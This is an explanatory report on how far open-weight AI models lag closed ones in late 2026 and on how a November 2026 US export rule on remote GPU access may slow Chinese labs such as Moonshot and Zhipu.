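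When Mobvoi launched Sequence Monkey, application companies did not have a strong open model to build on. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, compared models across four tests, setting the best result of the period at 100. Llama 2, the leading open model of mid-2023, scored 39.9, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. Open models did not catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024. In December 2024, DeepSeek's V3 scored 94.1, against 95.5 for GPT-4o, then a leading closed model. An application company that wanted a strong model under its own control had good reason to consider training one in 2023, but that reason had largely gone by early 2025.

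The gap has since stayed at a few months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures it as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2, by then the leading closed model, had 368. When Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, the gap was 64 days, compared with 95 days for K3 and 130 days for DeepSeek's R1 at their releases. The method leaves out models that laboratories have not released, so it may understate the gap between the companies.

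Other measures give a larger gap. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026 across many tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity, with Zhipu's GLM-5.3 the best of the open models. By any of these measures, Moonshot and Zhipu are close enough to the frontier to count against the view that only a few American companies can stay near it. They do not refute the looser view that a few companies in each country can.

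### The chip rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, US export controls mainly restricted the sale of advanced chips to China. A Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a data centre abroad, such as in Malaysia. A rule that took effect on 19 November closes much of this gap. The US Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around the existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

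Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client guide, explains that a supplier needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China. This includes foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, so splitting the work between them does not avoid the limit. Zhang Xin's 2023 estimate for a model like GPT-3 assumed a thousand chips running for a month, and K3 has sixteen times as many parameters as GPT-3.

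The rule also requires licences for sending such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts companies based in the United States. Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

Moonshot thinks the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The gap that Raschka measures widens by a day for every day without a new model, so doubling the time between releases would add about three months to Moonshot's average lag, even if each new Kimi came out as close to the frontier as the last.

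Zhipu has already delayed GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November. One of the sources told The Business Times that the delay was partly due to OpenAI and Anthropic getting better at preventing other companies from distilling their models, and that the chip rule could push the release into 2027. Meanwhile, Zhipu has released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model a quarter of that size. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match much larger models.

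If these accounts are right, the Chinese startups kept up at low cost partly because they could rent American chips abroad and learn from American models. A White House official has accused Moonshot of training K3 on restricted chips and distilling competitors' models. The company has not responded to requests for comment. Money alone would not replace either resource. Moonshot can still raise billions, with Goldman Sachs among the banks working on its listing, because the controls apply to chips and not to investment, as Constantin points out. But that money buys less if Moonshot cannot rent the chips it needs. Downloaded models will keep working, so companies like Mobvoi would not lose what they have, but they might wait longer for improvements.
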